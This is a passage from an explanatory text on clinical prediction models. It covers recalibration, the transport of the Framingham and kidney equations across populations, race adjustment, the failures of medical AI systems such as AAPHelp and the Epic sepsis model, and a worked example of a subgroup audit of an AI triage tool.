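They tried this procedure on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless enough to be called indolent. The model was developed on hospital patients, 20% of whom had an indolent cancer. The new patients were 278 men from a Dutch screening programme, 49% of whom had one. The model's predicted probabilities of indolent cancer were far too low for these men. The intercept needed a shift of +2.58, enough to turn a predicted 10% into 59%. But the calibration slope was 1.01, so the weights were right on average and the procedure changed only the intercept.

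Re-estimating all seven weights made the model fit far better than the original, but nearly all of the improvement came from the new intercept. One of the weights changed sign, and the calibration slope fell to 0.86 after correction for overfitting.

The second example is a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Of the new patients, 34% died, against 24% in the derivation data, but the intercept needed no change because the model already accounted for the new patients' worse findings. If a hospital had seen the higher death rate and raised everyone's predicted risk, a model that was right on average would have overestimated risk.

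The calibration slope here was 1.25, which means the predicted risks were too close to average. With 822 patients, the procedure led to re-estimating all the weights. The c-statistic rose only from 0.84 to 0.85, and by a measure of overall fit the revised model was no better than the recalibrated one. A statistical test can detect changes in the weights that are too small to matter to patients.

The danger is clearer when a model is updated repeatedly. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, took a model of death within a year of a lung transplant and updated it every three months from 2010 to 2015. They based each update on about 456 new patients and 60 deaths, and tested it on the next quarter's patients.

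| Each quarter | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score (lower is better) | c-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Shift and rescale | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Re-estimate everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A slope of 0.02 means that the predicted risks were far too extreme, though they still ranked patients a little better than chance. Estimating 15 numbers from 60 deaths leaves only four deaths per number. Schnellinger and colleagues also tried using the latest two years of patients for each update, which gave about 32 deaths per number. Full re-estimation then did as well as recalibration on the Brier score but still ranked patients slightly worse.

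Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about heart attack patients in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (2004), using samples ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 with 700. They preferred small updates and would attempt larger ones only with a relatively large sample and with shrinkage, which pulls each new weight partway back towards its recalibrated value.

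Even a new intercept needs more patients than a small subgroup usually has. Take a group of 400 patients, all at similar risk, of whom 20 die. The corrected risk is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to nearly 8%. To notice an error in the first place, a study needs roughly

n ≥ 7.85 × w / δ²

patients for an 80% chance of detecting it, according to Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*. Here δ is the average error in the predicted risk and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the patients' predicted risks p. If the predicted risk is 10% and the error is two percentage points, that takes about 1,770 patients. If the subgroup is a tenth of the hospital's patients, the hospital has to collect 17,700.

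### Errors that recalibration cannot reach

Suppose a model gives each of 100 infants and 100 older children a 10% risk of injury, and 15 of the infants and 5 of the older children turn out to be injured. The model is perfectly calibrated for the 200 children together, but no recalibration can separate the two groups, because it uses only the model's score and must give children with the same score the same new risk.

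To isolate the errors that recalibration can't repair, Ebrahim and colleagues split a model's errors into four parts. Three depend only on the score: predicted risks that are too high or too low overall, predicted risks that are too extreme or too close to the average, and a curved relation between predicted and actual risk. Recalibration can repair all three if it can fit a curve. The fourth part is error that varies among patients with the same score, and correcting it requires revising the model.

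The usual check, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, often misses that fourth part. It sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and compares predicted with observed outcomes in each band, so infants and older children with the same score are grouped together. In simulations with 1,000 new patients, Ebrahim and colleagues introduced three errors of this type. Their procedure detected them 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 46% to 58% for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

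When a model is badly off, one recommendation is to split the new patients in half at random, choose and make the correction on one half, and test the corrected model on the other. This is sound, but it leaves only half the patients for each step, in a subgroup that may have had too few to begin with. Testing on the patients used to derive the model is no substitute, because ordinary logistic regression makes the predicted outcomes add up to the actual ones in those patients and the calibration slope equal 1, even if the model is wrong for new patients.

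### Framingham in other populations

The Framingham heart risk score is probably the best-known case of a model corrected for whole populations. Researchers derived it from white, middle-class residents of a Massachusetts town. In *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores*, D'Agostino, Grundy and colleagues (2001) tested its equations on 23,424 people from six other American studies. The equations predicted heart attack and coronary death within five years reasonably well for white and Black men and women, but systematically overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women.

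The equations have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(b₁(x₁ − m₁) + b₂(x₂ − m₂) + …)

where S is the share of average people who stay free of heart disease over the period, and the m's are the average values of the risk factors. To recalibrate, researchers keep the weights and put in the new population's S and m's. Suppose S is 0.90 in the old population and 0.98 in the new one, with the same averages. Someone whose risk factors make the exponential equal to 3 has a risk of 1 − 0.90³, or 27%, by the old equation and 1 − 0.98³, or 6%, by the new one.

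After this correction, the equations worked well in the groups they had misjudged. It's less clear whether the correction adjusted for ethnicity, place or period, because all three changed together, as they did when the San Francisco Syncope Rule was applied in New York. The Hispanic men came from a study in Puerto Rico that began in 1965, and the Japanese American men from one in Honolulu. A correction based on men in Puerto Rico in the 1960s may not suit a Mexican American in Texas today.

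The Framingham equations needed a much larger correction in China. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2004), in *Predictive Value for the Chinese Population of the Framingham CHD Risk Assessment Tool*, applied them to about 30,000 adults aged 35 to 64 in 11 provinces. Among the tenth of men with the highest predicted risks, the equations predicted that 20% would develop coronary disease within ten years, but only 3% did. The risk factors raised risk by about as much as they had in Framingham, so the team kept their weights and changed the baseline risk and the average risk-factor levels. This brought the predictions much closer to the observed rates.

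In *An appraisal of the calibrated Framingham equation for Chinese* (2004), Chan, Wun and two other Hong Kong doctors then assessed whether they could use the result. They found the study acceptable overall, though it had lost track of 35% of its participants. But when they programmed the recalibrated equation, it unexpectedly gave women over 52 a higher risk of coronary disease than men of the same age. They suspected that women's risk rises after menopause in a way the equation could not capture. If so, the error was in the weights, and a new baseline would not have corrected it.

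The women's equation may also have been based on too few cases. Chan and colleagues point out that smoking appeared to protect Chinese women, and that only one woman who smoked had a coronary event.

Later studies also found errors after recalibration. *Estimation of 10-year risk of fatal and nonfatal ischemic cardiovascular diseases*, which developed new equations from Chinese data, reports that recalibrated Framingham models overestimated coronary risk by about 97% in men and 228% in women. The predicted risk for women was more than three times the observed risk. Leung, Lin and colleagues, in *Framingham risk score for predicting cardiovascular disease in older adults*, also found overestimates in Hong Kong despite recalibration, although they lacked good data on new cases and laboratory results. A recalibrated model therefore needs its own external validation, as a new model does.

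### A correction by ethnicity is an input

Suppose a hospital finds that its model overestimates risk in one ethnic group and shifts the intercept for that group only. Its score is now

Z + c × g

where g is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. That is a model with ethnicity as a predictor and c as its weight. Printing a separate chart for the group, or recalibrating after the main model has run, doesn't change this. If c is −1.05, two patients with the same findings can get risks of 20% and 8%, and the doctor may treat one and not the other.

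The alternative is to give them the same number, knowing that on past evidence it is wrong for at least one of them. Most of the argument about race in medical equations comes down to which of these is worse, and in which decision. (The law on discrimination is a further constraint.)

Sample size complicates the choice, because including ethnicity as a predictor can make predicted risks less precise for a small ethnic group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) works through a model for kidney injury in intensive care, using records that were 72% White and about 2% Asian. With ethnicity as a predictor, the usual calculation gives a sample size of at least 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian. The 95% interval around an individual's predicted risk would then be 13 percentage points wide on average for White patients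 and 35 for Asian patients. Without ethnicity, and with 511 patients, it would be 17 points wide for both.

Narrow intervals alone don't justify leaving ethnicity out, because they measure only how much the estimate would move if researchers drew another sample. If Asian patients' true risk is higher than the shared formula allows, their narrow intervals are in the wrong place. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that precision doesn't cover all aspects of fairness. The problem largely went away in the full dataset of 20,413 patients.

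### The kidney equation

Doctors use the level of creatinine in the blood to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that builds up when filtering slows. An equation from 2009 used creatinine, age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the derivation data had faster measured filtration at the same creatinine level. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney societies recommended a new equation without race.

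For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the old kidney-function equation gives 63 ml/min if he is Black and 54 if he isn't. The new one gives 58 either way. A result that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so under the new equation the Black man is newly diagnosed, while the other man's diagnosis doesn't change.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the equations' estimates with directly measured kidney filtration in 4,050 people, about one in seven of them Black. The table gives the median error in ml/min, adjusted for body size.

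| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the race term and keeping the rest of the equation is the worst option for Black patients. The 2021 creatinine equation is more accurate for them because the researchers re-estimated the whole equation without race, which split the error between the groups. But people who say that removing race worsened calibration have a point, because the gap between the groups' errors more than doubled, from about 3 to about 7.5.

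The direction of the error matters as well as its size. An estimate of kidney filtration that is too high can delay a diagnosis, a referral or a place on the transplant list, where US patients can start to accrue waiting time once filtration falls to 20 mL/min. In 2023 the American transplant network began requiring hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to cut the dose of a drug the patient needs, or to turn down a healthy kidney donor. No single equation is best both for decisions where a high estimate does harm and for those where a low estimate does.

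The last row of the table supports measuring the cause instead. Cystatin C is a protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does, and adding it nearly removes the error for Black patients without asking anyone's race. A cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test, and many laboratories don't run it routinely.

The usual explanation for the race term was that Black patients have more muscle. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, adjusted for body composition, but a difference between the groups remained. Replacing race with muscle mass would therefore have left some of the error in place. The better marker worked even though nobody had fully explained why creatinine differed between the groups.

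Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) make the broader case against race adjustment in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They argue that race is a social category that groups together people with very different ancestry and circumstances, and that many adjustments steer attention or resources away from Black patients. An adjustment can also build the effects of poor care into the formula as if they were biological.

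Some race adjustments make up for poorly recorded data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied predictions of bowel cancer. A family history predicted cancer better in White participants than in Black ones, probably because the records of Black families were less complete. When the model included race, it flagged more Black participants as high-risk. Removing race from the model would therefore hurt the people whose records are worst. Better family histories would be a better remedy, but a hospital can't collect them from relatives who died undiagnosed.

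### PREVENT and who loses treatment

In 2013, American heart associations introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations, with separate versions for Black and White women and men. The American Heart Association's replacement, PREVENT, came out in 2023 and drew on data from more than six million adults. It has separate equations for women and men but does not use race. It adds kidney function as a predictor, and doctors can also include a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code, which directly measures some of what race may have stood in for.

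PREVENT gives much lower risk estimates than the older equations. Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) applied both sets of equations to a national sample of adults aged 40 to 75. The average estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was 8.0% with the older equations and 4.3% with PREVENT. Among Black adults, it was 10.9% with the older equations and 5.1% with PREVENT.

Dropping race can't explain most of this, since average estimated risk fell by almost half for everyone. The older equations were already known to overestimate risk, and they were based on people enrolled decades earlier, when heart disease was more common. To isolate the effect of dropping race, researchers would have to fit PREVENT to the same data with and without race, then compare calibration within each group.

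At the existing treatment thresholds, lower risk estimates mean fewer prescriptions. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, estimated that the number of US adults taking or eligible for treatment would fall by 14.3 million for statins and 2.6 million for blood pressure drugs. The changes would affect twice as many men as women, and a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. They projected that the lost treatment could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

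That is a large number, but it amounts to roughly one event for every 130 to 160 people who would lose eligibility, and those people would also be spared ten years of pills. Doctors chose the threshold when risk estimates ran higher, so the events wouldn't be a fault in an accurate model. If a 7.5% risk by the old equations really meant about 4%, doctors were in effect treating at 4% and can choose to continue. American guidelines on high blood pressure adopted PREVENT in 2025 with a threshold of 7.5%, but it applies to a broader outcome that includes heart failure, so it is not directly comparable with the old threshold.

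Lowering the threshold for everyone would restore treatment to many Black adults without putting race back into the equation. But if PREVENT underestimates their risk more than other people's, some Black patients would still go untreated at a true risk for which White patients get a statin.

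## Do medical AI systems fail in the same ways?

Medical AI systems mostly fail in the same ways as clinical decision rules. A different mix of patients, a different definition of the outcome or the passing of time can reduce the accuracy of an AI system as easily as that of a rule. AI systems can also go wrong by using information that no rule would include, such as the make of an X-ray machine or a patient's income.

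### AAPHelp leaves Leeds

One of the first medical AI systems was AAPHelp, which Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built to find the cause of sudden abdominal pain. According to *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026), doctors recorded the patient's history and examination on a structured paper form, and staff entered the answers into a 4.7-tonne computer. Up to 20 minutes later, the computer gave a probability for each possible diagnosis.

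For each disease D on its list, the program multiplied how common the disease was by how common each of the patient's findings was among people with that disease:

score for D = P(D) × P(finding 1 | D) × P(finding 2 | D) × …

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities. Suppose 30% of patients have appendicitis, and 60% of them describe the pain as sharp. The other 70% have harmless pain, and 20% of them describe it as sharp. For a patient with sharp pain, the scores are 0.18 and 0.14, so the probability of appendicitis is 56%. If 40% of people with harmless pain in another city call it sharp, the correct probability there is 39%. The program would still give 56%, because its numbers come from the first city.

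In 1971 the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of some 300 patients in Leeds, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. When researchers tried it at a Copenhagen hospital five years later, it was right only 65% of the time. Lilford's *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on 'Big Data'* attributes the drop to differences in age, sex and referral patterns.

Lea and Jones give further reasons in a 2024 article, which A Country Doctor quotes at length in *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*. Pancreatitis looked different in Copenhagen, possibly because people drank differently, and patients described their pain differently. The Leeds data also left out patients with urinary stones or inflamed fallopian tubes, because they took a different route through the hospital, while the Copenhagen data included them. A program that can choose only from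 a fixed list of diseases will be wrong about every patient whose disease isn't on it.

The team responded by collecting more varied data. By the time of the trial reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), the program compared each patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries. Wong and colleagues write that accuracy then differed much less between sites. But in the 1986 trial, at eight British centres, the program's top diagnosis was right in only 68% of the cases that doctors ran through it, hardly better than in Copenhagen. The program's accuracy depended partly on how well doctors had examined the patient, and junior doctors had collected much of the information in this trial, whereas more experienced ones had done so in the original Leeds study.

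The trial also tested how much of the benefit came from the computer. Doctors' first diagnoses were right 45.7% of the time before the trial, 56.7% with the structured forms alone, and 64.8% with forms and computers. So a good part of the improvement came from the forms, which made doctors ask every question. Wong and colleagues say that the forms and other changes in routine mattered more than the computer's advice, but Adams and colleagues estimated that forms and computers contributed about equally.

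At one Scottish hospital, the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, while the resident doctors' accuracy stayed about the same. One of the original researchers recalls that doctors gradually stopped using the program for obvious cases, which alone could explain the drop, although it looks like the drift that affects rules. If the program was right in 95% of obvious cases and 55% of the others, and 58% of cases were obvious, its overall accuracy would have been 78%. Once doctors stopped entering the obvious cases, it would have been 55%, even if the program and the hospital's patients had not changed.

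*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) reports that de Dombal came to doubt that such a program, built from one site's data, could work at others. An even earlier program, from 1961, had also failed on outside data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a c-statistic of 0.76 to 0.83.

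*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The c-statistic was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients flagged.

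The main explanation is again the definition of the outcome. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and timed its onset from when doctors acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question.

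The timing of the predictions mattered a great deal. The original model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested three different sets of predictions from 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Predictions counted | c-statistic | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
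|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors first tested or treated for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A c-statistic of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may come from the method, since ending the evaluation at the first test or treatment leaves the model less information about patients with sepsis. But an alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis, and the model was of almost no use during that period.

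A clinical decision rule can have the same flaw, but it uses only a few findings, so anyone can read them and see whether one is a doctor's reaction to the disease.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that combines many decision trees and that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four American health systems that had each tuned it first. They compared the health systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases.

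| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. It also kept most of its advantage when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors acted, a test the old model had failed. On that test, the new model's c-statistic was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

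But the same score doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital. A Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, possibly far fewer. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, so 60% of the cases they included is about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

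The study may also overstate the model's accuracy, because doctors could see the alerts and the study's definition of sepsis requires that a doctor order cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that make it count as correct. In the earlier examples, a successful model could instead make its own predictions look too high. The overstatement here was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new model was introduced. Two studies in which doctors never saw the scores also found c-statistics in the same range.

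*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients, using data from 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | c-statistic, all visits | c-statistic, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
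| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The largest group under any definition has more than twice as many patients as the smallest. The last column shows the effect of case mix. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Including them raises the c-statistic, just as the 20 high-risk patients did in the example of sore wrists. For a doctor on a ward, who sees only admitted patients, the model performs worse than the headline figure indicates.

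The other silent test covered three hospitals near Boston that had not tuned the model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a c-statistic of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and when they judged the predictions hour by hour, the average c-statistic was 0.62. The first method gave 6 false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours. Simulating this lowered the c-statistic to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later, correct ones.

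The hour-by-hour figure is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that the other two studies found when they judged individual predictions over the next 8 or 12 hours. The hospitals in those studies had tuned the model. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay may also be a harder test, because the model can't score better simply because sepsis usually starts soon after arrival. Decision rules rarely raise this problem, since a doctor normally applies a rule once.

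Tuttle and colleagues also broke down the results by age, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Age | Cases of sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The model had its best c-statistic in the youngest group, where it missed nearly two thirds of the cases. It can rank young patients well and still give most of those with sepsis a score below 25, because young patients' risk is generally low. With 54 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 23% to 49%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In the oldest group, the same threshold flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis.

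Differences by race were smaller. Sensitivity ranged from 57% to 63%, and every group except White patients had fewer than 100 cases. Wong and colleagues compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity at the four health systems and found that it varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared c-statistics, and the figures from Boston show that a model can have a good c-statistic and a badly placed threshold.

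### A hip fracture model that relied on the scanner

A clinical decision rule uses only the findings on its list, but a model that reads X-rays can use anything in the image. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) that researchers trained to find hip fractures in 17,587 X-rays of 6,768 patients. The model had a c-statistic of 0.78 on patients held back for testing.

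The researchers then compared each fracture patient with similar patients who had no fracture. When the patients were matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether they had recently fallen, the c-statistic dropped to 0.67. When they were also matched on hospital factors, such as the scanner's make and model and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

A model can predict a diagnosis from the scanner that took the image. Suppose a hospital X-rays 80% of its fracture patients, but only 30% of its other patients, on the scanner in the emergency department. A model that recognized the scanner and ignored the bone would have a c-statistic of 0.75 there, but 0.5 at a hospital with only one scanner. According to *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, the hip fracture model relied heavily on the scanner's brand and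 model and the date of the order, although its only input was the image.

An ordinary test on held-back patients from the same hospitals can't detect this, because the same scanners serve the same kinds of patients there. Bootstrapping wouldn't help either. An external validation might reveal that something was wrong, but matching identified the cause.

Lasko and colleagues object to calling such patterns cheating. They argue that radiologists also want to know who ordered the film and why, and that the model was never trained to prefer clues from the bone to clues from the scanner. This is fair as long as the model is used only where it was trained. But a doctor who already knows that the patient fell and that the order was urgent learns nothing from a model that infers the same facts from the image.

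Disagreement among the people who label training data also carries over into image models. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. They all agreed on only 52, and the median kappa between pairs was 0.59, just below the minimum the Ottawa team set for a single finding. A model's measured accuracy would depend on which radiologist labeled the X-rays.

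### Away from home

One model's bad result could be bad luck, so it helps to compare many systems. Evans's *the home field algorithm* summarizes Chen and colleagues' review of 171 studies that compared AI with clinicians. All the systems had regulatory approval or were in active clinical use.

| Where the study took place | Accuracy of AI | Accuracy of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| The country or city where developers built the system | 82.9% | 77.3% |
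| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The AI systems outperformed clinicians in the settings where they were developed, but elsewhere the difference was small enough to be chance. The two groups of studies tested different systems, so the 9-point drop doesn't measure how much a typical system's performance would fall in a new setting. Clinicians did about equally well in both groups, so the cases in the new settings were probably not much harder.

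Training a model on data from more sites helps, but perhaps only at those sites. Lasko and colleagues report that adding a second site's data usually restores a model's performance there, but its performance at a third site can be almost random. A model trained on data from several hospitals can often identify which hospital a record came from and then learn separate patterns for each.

The effect on care also varies between settings, even if the software works as intended. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials of AI that points out suspicious growths during an examination of the gut. At 12 English hospitals, the software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 48.4% to 56.6%. In an international trial of people with Lynch syndrome, who inherit a high risk of bowel cancer,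 doctors found an average of 0.64 adenomas per examination both with and without the software. Doctors may already examine these patients so carefully that the software has little left to find.

A trial at a single centre found that AI reduced the share of stomach tumours that were missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found tumours in 1.42% of people with AI and 1.25% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trials measured different things, but hospital staff who had read only the first would probably have expected a bigger benefit.

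### Changing only the description of the patient

Because large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, take in and produce text, researchers can write up a case, change only the patient's income, ethnicity or housing, and see whether the advice changes. This experiment would be pointless with most clinical decision rules. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, would give the same advice whatever the patient's income, because income isn't one of the findings they use.

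In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, some commercial and some open, on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. They wrote 32 versions of each case with the same clinical details. One version gave no social background, and each of the others described the patient as belonging to a different group. They collected more than 1.7 million answers.

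The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the researchers' doctors thought justified. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as having a high income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes.

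Some differences of this kind are justified. Age changes the risk of a bleed in the brain, so a model would be worse if it gave the same advice about a head injury at 30 and 80. A difference based on income is more clearly an error, because income doesn't change what a scan could show. Income may affect whether a patient can pay, but the doctor and the patient, not the model, should raise that.

The experiment can also miss errors. A model could give the same advice to every group and still be wrong more often for one, for instance because a disease causes different symptoms in women. Detecting this requires data from real patients with known outcomes.

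All nine models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have replaced them. The newer models' biases may be smaller or larger, or may affect other groups, so a hospital can't use these figures to predict how a model released in the second half of 2026 will behave. It would have to repeat the experiment with the model it plans to use.

The performance of language models also depends on how much information they get. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, which have since been superseded. The researchers revealed 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms, then adding examination findings and test results. With all the information, every model named the right diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Early on, when a doctor would list the diagnoses worth testing for,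 every model failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time.

The results for final diagnoses may slightly overstate the models' ability, because the models could have seen published cases in training. The study didn't vary the patients' backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether weak early reasoning affects some groups more. It might well, because doctors have less information to enter for patients who speak another language or have no previous records.

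### What is new compared with a rule

The AAPHelp forms made doctors ask every question. A language model that reads ordinary notes doesn't impose that requirement. If a note doesn't mention vomiting, the child may not have vomited, or nobody may have asked, and the model has to handle the missing information somehow. Missing records affected PECARN's abdominal rule in Hong Kong in the same way, but the researchers there had seven specific findings to look for, while an auditor working with free text has no such list.

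Without a list of inputs, it is also hard to tell what a model uses. Apfel and colleagues' nausea score has four inputs, so a hospital can check the list to see whether ethnicity affects the score. The second Epic model also has a list, though a longer one, of 66 inputs chosen from 900 candidates. For a language model, every word in the note is an input, including the patient's name and address, so deleting the line that gives the patient's ethnicity may not remove that information.

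A doctor might write that a child "blacked out for a moment" or had "a brief loss of consciousness", and tick the same box on a form for both, but a language model may give different advice for each wording. It may even give different advice for the same note on two occasions, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. An auditor could submit each case in two wordings and calculate kappa between the two sets of advice, as the Ottawa team did for pairs of doctors.

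Finally, a printed rule stays the same until someone publishes a new one, while software can change without the doctor noticing. The name "Epic sepsis model" already covers several different models. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first, and each organization that tunes the second version ends up with a slightly different model. A company that runs a language model on its own computers may replace it overnight, and a hospital can change the model's behaviour by editing the standing instructions that go with every case. Strictly speaking, an external validation applies only to the version the researchers tested.

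Some of these differences are also advantages. Hospitals can tune a model to their own patients, which is probably one reason the second Epic model did so much better than the first. A language model can give some advice about patients whom a rule excludes, such as people on warfarin under the Canadian CT head rule, but that advice needs testing as much as any rule does.

AI systems are also much easier to test than doctors. Researchers can run the same case through a model with 32 different patient descriptions in a few minutes. Each run is independent of the others, whereas an emergency doctor would soon recognize the case.

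## How is an AI system audited subgroup by subgroup?

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI triage tool for its emergency department. The tool reads the nurse's note and the patient's vital signs, then estimates the risk that the patient will die or need intensive care or emergency surgery within two days. Patients with an estimated risk of 5% or more see a doctor at once, and everyone else waits in turn. The vendor reports good overall results, but the hospital wants to know how well the tool works for each group of patients it treats.

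This hospital and its figures are imaginary. Its audit follows the steps in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022): scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

Scoping means writing down what the tool is for and what harm it could do. The worst outcome here is a patient with internal bleeding who waits for hours because the tool gave a low risk, which points to sensitivity as the main measure. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) argues that the decision should determine the measure. With a sepsis alert, missed cases do the most harm, so auditors should compare missed cases across groups. When doctors discuss a predicted risk of death with families, the number itself has to be right, so calibration comes first. The triage tool needs both sensitivity and calibration, because a 5% threshold only makes sense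 if a predicted risk of 5% matches the actual rate.

In the mapping step, staff follow a patient from arrival onwards and list what could go wrong. They score each risk for severity and likelihood to decide what to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn that these scores only rank the risks and don't measure how safe the tool is.

Doctors and nurses then choose the subgroups. Age is an obvious choice. A nurse adds patients who take beta-blockers, because these drugs slow the heart and can hide the fast pulse that often accompanies bleeding or infection. Another nurse adds patients who need an interpreter, because their notes tend to be short. To keep the arithmetic simple, each patient counts in only one of four groups, and the two age groups include only patients who are in neither of the other two.

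The auditors also collect the tool's version number, a description of its training data and any earlier test results. They don't need the program's code. Liu and colleagues say that auditors can get most of the same benefit by submitting cases and seeing the outputs.

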